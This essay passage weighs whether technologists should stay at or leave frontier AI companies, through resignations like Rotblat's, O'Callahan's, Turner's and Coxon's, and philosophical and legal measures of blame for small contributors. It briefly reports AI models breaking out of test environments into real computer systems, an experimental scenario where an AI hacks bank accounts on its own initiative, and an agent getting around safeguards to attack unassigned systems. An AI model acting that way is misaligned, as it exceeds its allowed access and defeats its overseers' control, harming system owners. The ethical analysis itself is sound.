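The formula is too easy to satisfy on paper. With a million lives at stake, saving 21 of them in expectation means lowering the chance of disaster by about 1 in 47,000. An engineer who raises safety concerns at a monthly meeting could easily believe that she achieves that much, and nobody could prove her wrong. Her contribution to the harm is just as hard to observe, but she has better evidence for it than for any good the meetings do, because her employer pays her a large salary to speed up the work.

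For Carlsmith, the good comes from the job itself, but he acknowledges an objection. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their written instructions, rather than from systems that obey badly written ones, so even perfect instructions would prevent very little harm. He gives this objection some weight but thinks the work is worth trying.

Other critics think people who fear AI should work to restrain its development, and that they can do this best outside companies with strong incentives to resist restraint. Carlsmith replies that a slowdown gives people time for safety research, which somebody then has to do, and that companies can support restraint by sharing credible evidence of danger. His answer is weaker on the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. He joined the company despite agreeing that this is a real drawback.

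### Money, judgement and endorsement

Readers of Carlsmith's explanation pressed him hardest about equity, the company shares that make up much of Anthropic employees' pay. They argued that someone who helps decide whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune if the answer is no. Carlsmith agrees that this is a real conflict of interest and that refusing the shares would remove much of it. He decided to accept them for now, partly because he could donate the money and partly for his own security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He plans to arrange his finances so he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value, and says he may give up the shares if his role changes.

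Another Anthropic employee said he had argued for commercially costly measures and had never noticed his shares affecting his judgement. A reader replied that people are often unaware of what influences them. The employee agreed that he was probably biased in many ways, but thought his friends, status and secure job biased him far more than his shares did. If he is right, an employee who refuses equity removes the most visible influence on her judgement but leaves stronger ones in place. Her refusal would still be of some use to outsiders, who can ask whether she owns shares but cannot inspect her friendships.

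Carlsmith also expects his new colleagues to affect what he believes. He published most of his central views on AI before he joined, and he means to stay in touch with people who disagree with Anthropic. He won't rule out moving closer to his colleagues' views, because he might learn something from them. This seems reasonable, but learning from colleagues feels much the same as absorbing their assumptions. Readers can at least check for any change against his earlier writing.

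He had also settled beforehand what he could say in public. He needs Anthropic's approval to write about his own work there, but can otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If he finds he cannot write as much as he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

The remaining objection is that when a philosopher known for worrying about AI joins a company, outsiders will take this as a sign that the company is safe. Carlsmith hopes his explanation will show how much endorsement his choice implies. He accepts that it implies some, because he would be less comfortable at some of Anthropic's competitors. But far more people will hear that he joined than will read his reservations.

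Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the AI race even if its competitors do not, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so. He does not say what would show that the time had come. Without such a sign, an employee can keep believing that the company will stop when it should, no matter how long it continues.

### Joseph Rotblat and the German bomb

The physicist Joseph Rotblat, a Pole working in Britain when the Second World War began, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He thought the only way to deter Hitler from using it was for the Allies to have one too, so early in 1944 he joined the bomb project at Los Alamos in New Mexico. His justification would no longer hold if he learned that Germany was not going to build a bomb.

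In a 1985 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Rotblat recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its own bomb programme. His reason for joining no longer applied, so he asked to go home and left at Christmas. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going.

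Rotblat had asked some of those colleagues why they stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. They wanted to know whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the work should have stopped when the German threat disappeared, but feared damaging their careers.

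The argument about Japan was serious, and an American whose brother was fighting in the Pacific might have joined for that reason alone. For someone who had joined only because of Germany, it was a new justification that appeared just as the original one stopped applying. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, said in a 1981 BBC interview that he had joined because of the Germans and that it never occurred to him to reconsider when Germany was defeated. He called this immoral. Robert Wilson, who led a research division there, had organised a meeting about the bomb's effects on civilisation, yet in later life he could not understand why he had not left after the German surrender.

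Some scientists stayed and objected. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first publishing the surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. The petition went through official channels, and Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

Rotblat wrote his essay 40 years after the events, and most of what we know about his motives comes from him. The official explanation for his departure was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland, and that worry was certainly real. Even if his motives were more mixed than he remembered, he knew why he had joined and noticed when that reason no longer held.

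Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos did not visibly slow the Manhattan Project, which tested a bomb less than seven months later. Because he kept his reasons secret, his departure could not influence anyone else there either. His influence came later, when he helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. He and the conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

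An engineer who says that a less careful company would otherwise win the AI race has a justification much like Rotblat's. It is harder to tell when hers no longer holds, because she worries about several rivals in more than one country, and new ones may appear.

### Robert O'Callahan's chip tools

Robert O'Callahan had almost the same job as the invented engineer. He improved tools for designing chips at Google DeepMind, although his speciality was debugging software. In November 2025 he was thinking almost every day about resigning. He decided to keep weighing how far he was pushing the future in a better direction against his culpability for speeding up AI.

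The good O'Callahan had in mind was modest. He talked to colleagues about the dangers, encouraged people to push for regulation or at least to weaken Google's resistance to it, and left a copy of a book about AI and extinction in an office reading area. He also missed a chance to raise the subject with a senior executive, which he put down to cowardice. He ended with the Bible verse in which Esther is told that if she keeps silent, her people will be saved some other way, but that she may have become queen for such a moment. In the verse, the replaceable act is good rather than harmful, but keeping silent would still be a failure.

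In September 2026, O'Callahan announced on his blog, in *Goodbye Google* (2026), that he had resigned. His team was working on a new generation of chips that would make AI much cheaper and its responses much faster, and he thought AI was already advancing too fast. According to Financial Express, he had found it "practically impossible" to move to a Google project that would not speed up AI further. 凤凰网's *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026) reports that, as a follower of Jesus, he felt he should not ignore the effects of his work. He thinks the risk of disaster is probably high enough to make pursuing superintelligence in the near future irresponsible, though he does not consider disaster certain.

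He conceded most of the no-difference argument. He wrote that millions of people contribute to the acceleration of AI, so his slowing down would have a minimal effect, though not zero, and that some of his skills were rare. Infobae's *Un trabajador de Google abandona su puesto por temor a una IA* (2026) reports that he had considered trying to influence events from inside Google, but the effect did not seem significant and he could also have an influence elsewhere. In terms of the formula, he had concluded that *G* was close to zero and *E* was at least as large, so even a very small *H* made leaving the better choice.

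This is a strong argument for someone who can afford to leave. His case also shows the weakness of planning to keep reassessing without stating a condition for leaving. In November he thought his work was far removed from making AI more capable, and by September he thought its purpose was to speed AI up. It is hard to say when between those months he no longer had reason to stay. He eventually chose a leaving date that fitted a long-planned backpacking trip, and called it a coincidence that the date fell just after several other resignations.

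O'Callahan wants his future work to be "unambiguously pro-human". He plans, among other things, to study how AI agents debug code and whether better tools could make them more effective. If this work succeeds, it could also speed up AI development, because AI companies write a great deal of code. He would have to repeat the estimate he made at Google for each new project.

### Alex Turner's campaign

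Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, spent about three months trying to change the company's conduct before giving up. He began in January 2026, when Department of Homeland Security officers shot and killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in that department. The Pentagon was soon pressing AI companies to accept contracts with no limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and his main aim became preventing Google from signing one.

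In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published that July, Turner describes how he decided whom to persuade. He judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen if ten people who were very hard to replace, or perhaps even one, were ready to go. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support killer robots.

Dean suggested that Turner write to the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. None replied. Turner then posted a call to support Anthropic in an internal discussion channel. More than 125 people reacted with a heart, and he contacted them privately. Within a day or two, about 250 employees had signed a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop such a deal. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, but Turner does not think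 Dean used his influence to stop Google's own contract.

Turner also sought outside help. At a conference in Paris, he persuaded Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, to have his organisation poll its members on a statement supporting Anthropic. The poll never took place. Turner then wrote a 25-page counter-proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, and experts in military and surveillance law praised it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, passed it to senior policy staff. Managers had insisted that Google would not sign, but it did so before the policy staff had acted on the proposal.

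This is only Turner's account, and he warns readers that they cannot check his reports of private conversations. The people he criticises may have done more than he could see. He discusses this possibility in an appendix, along with the objection that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms anyway. This is another no-difference argument, and its prediction about the Pentagon is probably correct. But a refusal from Google would have added to Anthropic's, and the Pentagon would have found it harder to punish two of its main suppliers than one.

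In August, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Dean and several colleagues were leaving to start their own company and that Hassabis would become Google DeepMind's chairman. Axios connected the changes with Google's struggle to keep up with its rivals, not with the Pentagon. Google will invest in Dean's company, which suggests that Turner was right about how much Google values him.

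### Jacob Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon resigned in early September 2026 after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and were "gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were racing because they believed no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

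Coxon thus rejects the belief on which Carlsmith's case for Anthropic largely depends. He asked researchers at AI companies, including his former colleagues, whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or take the chance to call for different conditions. He told Axios, in *Scoop*, that fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive and helped justify pushing ahead. But he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and he worried about what the pressure to race would make it do later. His warning is therefore based on a forecast about the company, which is weaker support than evidence of misconduct would have been.

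Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. The company was then preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. By leaving when he did, he countered the suspicion that people who call AI dangerously powerful are really advertising it. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he would lose money if his warning frightened investors.

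Two of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him and stayed. Evan Hubinger wrote that staff really do believe AI could kill everyone, that he put the chance above 10% within a decade, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. He said the companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

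KEYT describes Coxon as relatively junior and says his post gained attention after Hubinger commented on it. If so, the post's reach depended partly on Hubinger, who had not resigned. He could confirm what Coxon said about the company's beliefs because he still worked there in a senior position. This is a point in favour of staying and speaking publicly, at least for someone whose employer tolerates it.

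Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies more shocking than the resignation. Someone who thinks his company's technology has a one in ten chance of killing everyone owes people an explanation for working there. Hubinger and Marks have one, because their job is to reduce that danger and Carlsmith's exception plausibly covers them. An engineer who shares their estimate but works on making the models more capable cannot give the same explanation.

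### What the departures changed

A resignation can have an effect by depriving the company of labour or by influencing other people. The lost labour does not seem to have mattered much in any of these three cases. O'Callahan's work may have been the hardest to replace, but chips take so long to design and manufacture that any delay will be hard to detect. Coxon's skills were scarce, but Anthropic had managed without him until four months before he left. Turner worked on safety, so Google lost the kind of labour that people worried about AI would want it to have.

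Turner also failed to achieve his main aim. He thinks he may have made the Pentagon more hesitant about the deal, but Google signed it. He has since published his proposed contract terms, which employees at other companies can use if they face the same decision. Through his effort inside the company, he learned in detail who had refused to act, and without that knowledge he would have had much less to say in his public account.

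Coxon had by far the largest audience. According to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Axios later reported over 115 million views of his announcement. Days after the announcement, Amodei called for a slower pace and his rivals supported the call.

Coxon's warning may have hastened Amodei's essay or made it easier for rivals to agree with it, but other causes were already at work. OpenAI's chief scientist had published a similar call shortly before Coxon resigned, and *Pacing the Frontier* had come out in July. That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

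If an engineer didn't give a warning, someone else might, just as someone else might do her work. Nolan says dramatic resignations are not uncommon in the AI industry, and Financial Express lists five other recent departures over safety from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If Coxon had stayed, another researcher might have had a similar effect a few weeks later. Anyone who discounts an engineer's share of the harm because someone else would have done her work must discount the credit for a resignation in the same way. O'Callahan's departure probably received more coverage because Coxon's had come first.

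A critic's departure can also make things worse inside the company, because it leaves the remaining staff a little more favourable to the work and with one fewer person to organise the next petition. This harm grows with the critic's influence, so it is smallest for someone like O'Callahan, who had looked for influence and found little.

### Writing the conditions down

Feynman's mistake was to forget why he had joined. An engineer can guard against this by writing down three things before she accepts a job or decides to stay in one.

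1. **The good that staying is meant to do.** It should be specific enough for a friend to tell whether it has happened, and it should be something her replacement would not do. "Being a voice for safety" is too vague. "Getting the company to give outside evaluators four weeks with every new system before launch" is specific enough.
2. **The evidence that it is happening, with a date.** She might write that by 1 June the evaluators will have had four weeks with the latest system, and that the head of testing will confirm that her proposal made a difference. The number of meetings she has attended is not evidence.
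3. **The condition for leaving.** She might decide to resign by 1 July if the evaluators still have no access, and at once if the company launches a system after they have advised against it.

A technologist who sets a condition for resigning should choose an event that other people can observe. Karnofsky felt pressure under Anthropic's old safety rules to conclude that a model was not dangerous. An engineer who promises to resign if she puts the risk above 10% will feel the same pressure to put it at 9%.

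If she stays because a less careful rival would otherwise win, she should also write down what would make this untrue, such as an enforceable agreement between the leading companies to slow down. The statements of support for Amodei's essay in September would not have met that condition, but they would have been a good reason to reread the document.

A condition is also much more reliable if it concerns an engineer's own conduct. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google on condition that nothing like the Pentagon contract would happen, but it happened anyway. He depended on Google to keep that condition. An engineer who has decided what would make her resign can do so without anyone's cooperation, if she can afford to.

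She therefore has to prepare for leaving while she still wants to stay. She can save enough to live on for several months, find out what her contract allows her to say after she leaves and, if she depends on a work visa, learn how long she could remain in the country. The review date should fall before her next shares vest, because she would be tempted to postpone the decision if a large payment were a few weeks away. She can also give a copy of the document to a friend outside the industry, who can ask her about it when the date arrives.

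A technologist who has set conditions for staying in her job may later learn something that makes them foolish. For example, a manager might have a good reason to postpone evaluators' access by a month, and resigning over the delay would achieve nothing. She can change the conditions, but she should keep the old version and write down why she changed it, preferably before the deadline. If she has achieved nothing by the deadline and finds herself writing a new reason to stay, she can ask whether she would have taken the job for that reason.

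## Judging how much blame a small contributor bears

An engineer who writes down her reasons for staying can use them to check her own conduct. Other people may judge her too, usually later and knowing more than she did. Suppose the disaster she feared has happened, and a journalist, a former colleague or an official inquiry is trying to judge how much blame she deserves as one of thousands of people who worked on the system.

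### Is blame divided?

Blame has no fixed total, though people often talk as if each of 1,000 contributors bore a thousandth of it. Dividing a total makes sense for compensation, because someone who has lost $1 million should get back $1 million in all, not $1 million from every wrongdoer. But if two people plan and commit a murder together, both are murderers, and sentencing one is no reason to give the other a lighter sentence. Equal division would also let a company halve everyone's blame by doubling its staff, because it ignores what each person's act did, which is the defect Parfit found in the share-of-the-total view.

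In March 2010, the computer scientist Keith Miller and others began "the Rules", a document that addresses the problem of many hands and rejects the restaurant-bill view. *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2012) reprints version 27, which more than 50 people from nine countries had signed. Under Rule 1, everyone who helps to create or release a computing artifact is morally responsible for it and for the effects they could foresee, and anyone who knowingly uses it shares that responsibility. Under Rule 2, responsibility is "not a zero-sum game", so one person's responsibility does not shrink simply because more people become involved.

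Under Rule 2, a person answers for an artifact's effects to the degree that she could reasonably have foreseen them, so contributors can bear different amounts of responsibility. A researcher who has seen alarming test results answers for more than a colleague who maintains the login page. The colleague cannot protect himself by not asking, because Rule 4 requires a reasonable effort to consider the wider system of people and institutions in which the artifact will operate. But the Rules offer no way to compare two people who foresaw the same harm when one of them contributed far more to it.

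### Does a bigger cause deserve more blame?

In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein discusses Proportionality, the principle that a person's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to her actual causal contribution to it. She finds it plausible, but uses a pair of murders as examples to show that it is very hard to apply.

Two assassins who know nothing of each other shoot the same victim at the same time, and he dies. In one version of the case, either bullet alone would have killed him, while in the other he is hardier and dies only because both hit him. The assassins' intentions and actions are the same in both versions, so the puzzle is whether each assassin is more responsible for the death in one version than in the other.

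If causing a death means supplying the force for it, each killer of the ordinary victim did everything needed to kill him, while each killer of the hardy victim did only half. If causing means that the outcome depends on the act, the ranking is reversed, because either assassin could have saved the hardy victim by not shooting, but neither could have saved the ordinary one. Bernstein adds a case in which 100 assassins each press a button that would kill the victim by itself. Many people feel that the number of assassins reduces each one's responsibility. She does not choose between the two ideas of causation, and she argues that no leading theory fully captures the differences that matter morally.

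Whichever idea is right, Proportionality makes blame depend partly on luck, which Bernstein calls "proportionality luck". The assassins had no control over how hardy their victim was. An engineer likewise has little control over whether her colleagues finish 80 pieces of work or 100, but her share of the causation may depend on that number.

Philosophers disagree about whether causation comes in degrees. Kaiserman (2016), in *Causal Contribution*, argues that an event either is or is not a cause, but that several causes of one effect can contribute to different extents, which he analyses in terms of probability. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs, in *Graded Causation and Moral Responsibility*, defend Proportionality and would measure an act's causal contribution by how close it came to being sufficient for the outcome, rather than necessary. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, rejects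 degrees of causation. She points out that prominent writers on war rely on them when they argue that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to an unjust war. If she is right, "I was only a very small cause" is not a coherent defence, though small contributors could still deserve less blame for other reasons, such as knowing less.

### Counting the changes that would make a person pivotal

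Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, a paper by two computer scientists published in 2004, propose an exact measure of how much an outcome depended on one person. Like Hart and Honoré's amended test of causation, the measure treats an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had some other facts been different. Chockler and Halpern count how many other facts would have to change. If *k* is the smallest such number, then

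degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

and someone whose act was not a cause gets 0.

If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five supporters would have to switch sides, making the result 6 to 5, before another supporter's vote became pivotal. So *k* is 5, and each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, every supporter is already pivotal, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The degrees need not add up to 1, so this measure also does not divide a fixed amount of responsibility among the contributors.

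Now take a software release that needs 80 contributions and gets 100. Any one contribution would be pivotal if 20 of the others had not been made, so *k* is 20 and each contributor's degree of responsibility is 1/21, or just under 5%. If the release had needed all 100, each contributor's degree would have been 1. A simple measure of how close each contribution came to being enough by itself gives a very different picture:

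| | Needs 80 contributions and gets 100 | Needs all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Chockler and Halpern's measure** | 1/21 | 1 |
| **Fraction of the required work that each person did** | 1/80 | 1/100 |

If a hundred people contribute to a harm and every contribution is needed, dividing the harm equally assigns each person one hundredth of it. Counting all the harm that would not have happened without that person assigns each of them the whole. A contributor who tells an inquiry that she was "one in a hundred" and a critic who replies that "it could not have happened without her" may therefore both be right.

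Chockler and Halpern see a related weakness in their measure. A voter on the winning side of a 100–99 election gets the same score as someone who elects the winner alone, although she could reasonably feel that she shares responsibility with many others. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for it. Still, Chockler (2016) says in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

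### Does an idle replacement lower the score?

The no-difference argument usually concerns someone who did not act, but the engineer built the tools. If she had refused, a replacement would have built them, so her work may have made no difference to the outcome. One might therefore expect her to be less responsible.

The replacement's availability does not lower the engineer's degree of responsibility, because *k* counts only facts that have to change from what they actually were. The replacement actually did nothing. If the engineer had also done no work, the tools would not have been built. The tools therefore depended on her without any other fact having to change, so *k* is 0 and her degree of responsibility is 1.

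The paper reaches the same result in an example about two children. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the breakage depends entirely on Suzy, so her degree of responsibility is 1.

Chockler and Halpern, however, allow the person building the model to rule out combinations of facts as unreasonable. Billy throws perfectly, so it is odd to imagine that Suzy doesn't throw and Billy misses. If we rule that out, we have to suppose that Billy never threw, which changes one fact and reduces Suzy's degree of responsibility to 1/2. An engineer's defender could similarly say that no sensible employer would leave her post empty with a good candidate on file. If we then suppose that there was no candidate, her degree also falls to 1/2, because we have changed one fact.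 The definition therefore ignores an idle replacement by default, but a modeller who finds it unbelievable that he would stay idle can count him.

Hinton's two defences affect his score differently. "Somebody else would have", which refers to people who did not do the work, leaves his score unchanged by default. "Thousands of others worked on it" lowers his score only if those others did more than was needed for the outcome.

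### What she believed

Degree of responsibility depends only on the facts, so Chockler and Halpern define blame separately. A person's degree of blame for an outcome is her expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations she considered possible before acting and weighted by how likely she thought each was. In their example, one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, the rest have blanks, and none of them knows who has the live bullets. The man who has them has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but if each man thinks the live bullets are equally likely to be in any of the ten guns, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

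Suppose the engineer is unsure how much work her colleagues will finish. Counting her own contribution, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the release gets 100 contributions, a 25% chance that it gets exactly the 80 it needs, and a 25% chance that it gets 79 and fails. Her degree of blame for the release is

0.5 × 1/21 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.27

which is nearly six times the 1/21 she would get if she were certain there would be 100. If 100 contributions do come in, she cannot use the surplus to excuse a choice she made without knowing about it.

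Chockler and Halpern recognise that a person's actual beliefs may be the wrong standard for judging blame. A doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and his patient dies. His degree of blame is zero given what he believed. But the danger is well documented, and a lawyer would argue that he should have known about it and checked. His blame is high if he is judged by what he should have believed.

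Judging blame by beliefs formed after the event gives a third answer, as another of their examples shows. A farmer sprays an insecticide that raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs the neighbour $300, so before anyone falls ill the spraying costs him $30 on average. Once the neighbour catches a cold, the chance that the spray caused it is 1/3, so the farmer's degree of blame is also 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

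The same thing happens to the engineer, whose work adds about 21 expected deaths after allowing for her replacement. Suppose the overall chance of a disaster was 10%. Once it has happened, the chance that it would not have happened without her is about 1 in 4,700, which corresponds to about 210 of the million deaths. The number rose tenfold only because the disaster occurred, while her work stayed the same, so an inquiry assessing her decision should use the figure of 21.

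The measure is also deliberately narrow. Chockler and Halpern write that President Truman was, in their sense, partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They add that this does not settle whether he acted wrongly, because their definitions leave out his intentions and what else he could have done.

### Lepora and Goodin on complicity

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for humanitarian organisations, and the philosopher Robert Goodin cover some of these omissions in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). One of their main cases is the aid given to Rwandan refugee camps in 1994. Many of the people who had just carried out the genocide controlled the camps and took supplies meant for refugees, so the aid workers helped them without wanting to.

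According to Lepora and Goodin, a person can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, though sharing it makes her complicity worse. Their formula is

pro tanto blameworthiness = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

*Pro tanto* means before weighing any good reasons the person had. The letters stand for four factors:

- RF, the responsibility factor, depends on how voluntary her act was and on whether she knew, or should have known, that it contributed to a wrong.
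- BF, the badness factor, is how bad the main wrong is.
- CF, the contribution factor, depends on things such as how central her act was, how close it was to the wrong, whether she could undo it and whether she helped to plan the wrong.
- SP is how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

Applying the formula to a frontier AI company starts with identifying a wrong. This example assumes that the wrong is the company's gamble with other people's lives, and that the gamble is unjustified. The table uses invented scores from 0 to 1 for each factor, with BF set at 0.8 for everyone.

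| | RF | CF | SP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip-tool engineer**, who believes in the danger and does not care whether her employer wins | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| **Researcher** who trains the models and wants them to be the best | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| **Chief executive**, who chose to race | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.80 |

Nobody can measure these factors precisely, so only the order means much. Lepora and Goodin treat someone who plans and carries out a wrong as a principal wrongdoer, not an accomplice, so the chief executive's row is best read as a benchmark for the other two.

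*Foresight.* RF multiplies everything else. Suppose the engineer joined a firm that made tools for phone chips and had no reason to expect that an AI company would use them. If her RF is 0.1, her total falls from 0.25 to 0.03. If she had suspected that one would and avoided asking, her total should stay at 0.25.

*Alternatives.* An engineer whose visa depends on her job, and whose child needs the health insurance, acts less freely than one with three other job offers. Lowering her RF to 0.5 reduces her total to 0.14. The chief executive can seldom use this excuse, even if he says that competition leaves him no choice, because he could resign and still be rich.

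Blame depends partly on how much control a contributor has. The engineer can withhold only her own work. A researcher who can halt a training run when a model behaves dangerously, but lets it continue, contributes much more than the hours he worked. Doubling his CF from 0.3 to 0.6 raises his total to 0.97.

*Shared purpose.* Kutz asks whether a person intends to do her part in what the group is doing, and all three people do. Lepora and Goodin's measure of shared purpose (SP) can distinguish between them because it comes in degrees. If the engineer wanted her company to win as much as anyone did, her SP would be 0.8 and her total would rise to 0.79, above the researcher's, although her work contributes a third as much as his.

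This last result seems too harsh. It arises because SP is not multiplied by BF or CF, so enthusiasm adds as much to blame for a small part in a minor wrong as for a large part in an atrocity. But the formula works well for Gerstein, who stayed in a murderous organisation to keep out someone worse. His BF was extreme and his CF was high, so his pro tanto blame was heavy even with an SP of zero. The good he hoped to do may excuse or justify him, but it has to be weighed separately. The same is true of an engineer who stays to win outside evaluators more time with each new system.

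### Two court cases

Courts have faced versions of the no-difference argument for a long time, and in two areas of law they have largely rejected it.

An accomplice can be guilty of a crime that would have happened without his help. In *State v. Tally* (Supreme Court of Alabama, 1894), a judge named Tally learned that his brothers-in-law had ridden off to kill a man named Ross, and that someone had sent Ross a warning by telegraph. Tally telegraphed the operator to keep the warning from Ross, and the brothers killed him. Nobody could show that the warning would have saved Ross, but the court held that it was enough that Tally's help made the killing easier, even if the brothers would have succeeded anyway. Tally lost his post as a judge.

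This rule would not make the engineer a criminal, because building AI is not in itself a crime and an accomplice must usually intend to help with one. Legal systems also differ in how severely they punish accomplices. American and English courts can generally sentence them as severely as the person who committed the crime, while German law requires a lower range of penalties for someone who only assisted.

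In tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened anyway. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes this "but-for" test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation there. American courts make an exception for overdetermined harm. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), a fire started by sparks from a locomotive merged with another fire, probably also due to someone's negligence, and the two destroyed Kingston's timber. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin made the railway pay for the whole loss, reasoning that otherwise each wrongdoer could escape liability by pointing to the other. Thompson makes the same objection to the excuse from alternative cause.

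The exception concerns fires that actually burned. A railway could not defend itself by showing that a rival's locomotive would have started a fire the next day. The engineer's replacement, who did not do the work, is much more like that rival than like the second fire.

Full liability can be hard on a minor wrongdoer. Chockler and Halpern point out that under joint and several liability, a victim can recover everything from whichever wrongdoer has money. Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, objects to this all-or-nothing approach and argues that defendants should be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss. This is attractive for compensation, but if a thousand small contributors each owed a thousandth of the loss, a victim might never recover enough to make suing worthwhile. It also does not follow that blame should be divided in the same way.

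### How observers judge developers

Most judgements of technologists happen outside court. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports a series of experiments on how ordinary people make them. Participants in Britain and the United States read an invented story in which an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts, then rated everyone involved on scales from 0 to 100.

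The fourth experiment, with 159 people in the final sample, included the system's developer. In one version, a user ordered the AI to break into the accounts. The developer had discovered in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway to outpace competitors. In the other version, the user asked the AI only to make money quickly and went shopping, and the AI chose on its own to hack. The developer in that version had not tested the AI enough to find the danger.

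| Average blame | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User ordered the hack, developer ignored test results** | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| **User asked only for money, developer tested too little** | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants blamed the developer heavily in both versions. They thought the developer who ignored the results was better able to foresee the harm (81 against 62), but they did not blame him significantly more. They seem to have agreed with Thompson that negligent ignorance is no excuse. They also blamed the first developer heavily even though he wanted to beat competitors. The second story did not mention this motive, but the stories also differed in other ways, so the effect of the motive alone is unknown.

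The results also bear on whether people divide a fixed amount of blame among everyone involved. In an earlier experiment with no developer, people gave the user who asked for money an average of 50 points of blame. When the story included a developer, the user's average fell to 36, even though the user in this version also left the AI unsupervised. The AI's score did not change significantly. Adding a second human therefore took some blame off the first, but total blame rose a great deal, because the developer received 82 points and the user lost only about 13. People's intuitions fall between equal division and Rule 2.

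These figures are not a reliable forecast of how people would judge an individual engineer. The "developer" in the story released the system, which makes it more like a chief executive or a whole company. Participants also thought the hack would have been unlikely without it, whereas the engineer's defence is that somebody else would have done her work, which Carro and Lagnado did not test.

### Responsibility without fault

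Another proposal gives small contributors more responsibility than any of these measures. The philosopher Luciano Floridi considers cases in which morally neutral actions by many people combine to cause serious harm. Under his account of distributed moral responsibility, everyone who was causally relevant to the outcome is fully responsible for it by default, whatever they intended, though this default can be overridden. In a 2016 article, Floridi calls this responsibility "faultless". His main aim is to give everyone in a network a reason to prevent future harm, and he does not mean that each of them deserves full blame for what happened.

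Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, apply the idea to people who build AI agents for penetration testing, which means breaking into a computer system to find its weaknesses. Security firms do this with the owner's permission, but criminals can use the same tools. Happe and his colleagues think the user may ordinarily bear the main responsibility, but on Floridi's view full responsibility could extend to the developers and researchers behind the tool, even those who wrote only one part of it and meant it for defenders.

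Happe and colleagues then describe a case where full blame would go too far. Suppose a toolmaker builds in the best safeguards available to stop an agent from attacking systems outside its assignment. Later, a user replaces the agent's language model with a more capable one, which gets around the safeguards in a way nobody could have anticipated. The toolmaker's code has not changed. They argue that his work may still be a cause of the harm, and that he may keep some duties as its maker, but that the case for blaming him is weaker. Blaming him fully would backdate his accountability to a time when he could neither foresee nor prevent the harm.

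A person can be responsible in Floridi's sense but deserve little blame. The toolmaker should still warn users, fix what he can and perhaps withdraw the tool, much as a driver whose brakes failed without warning should still stop and help.

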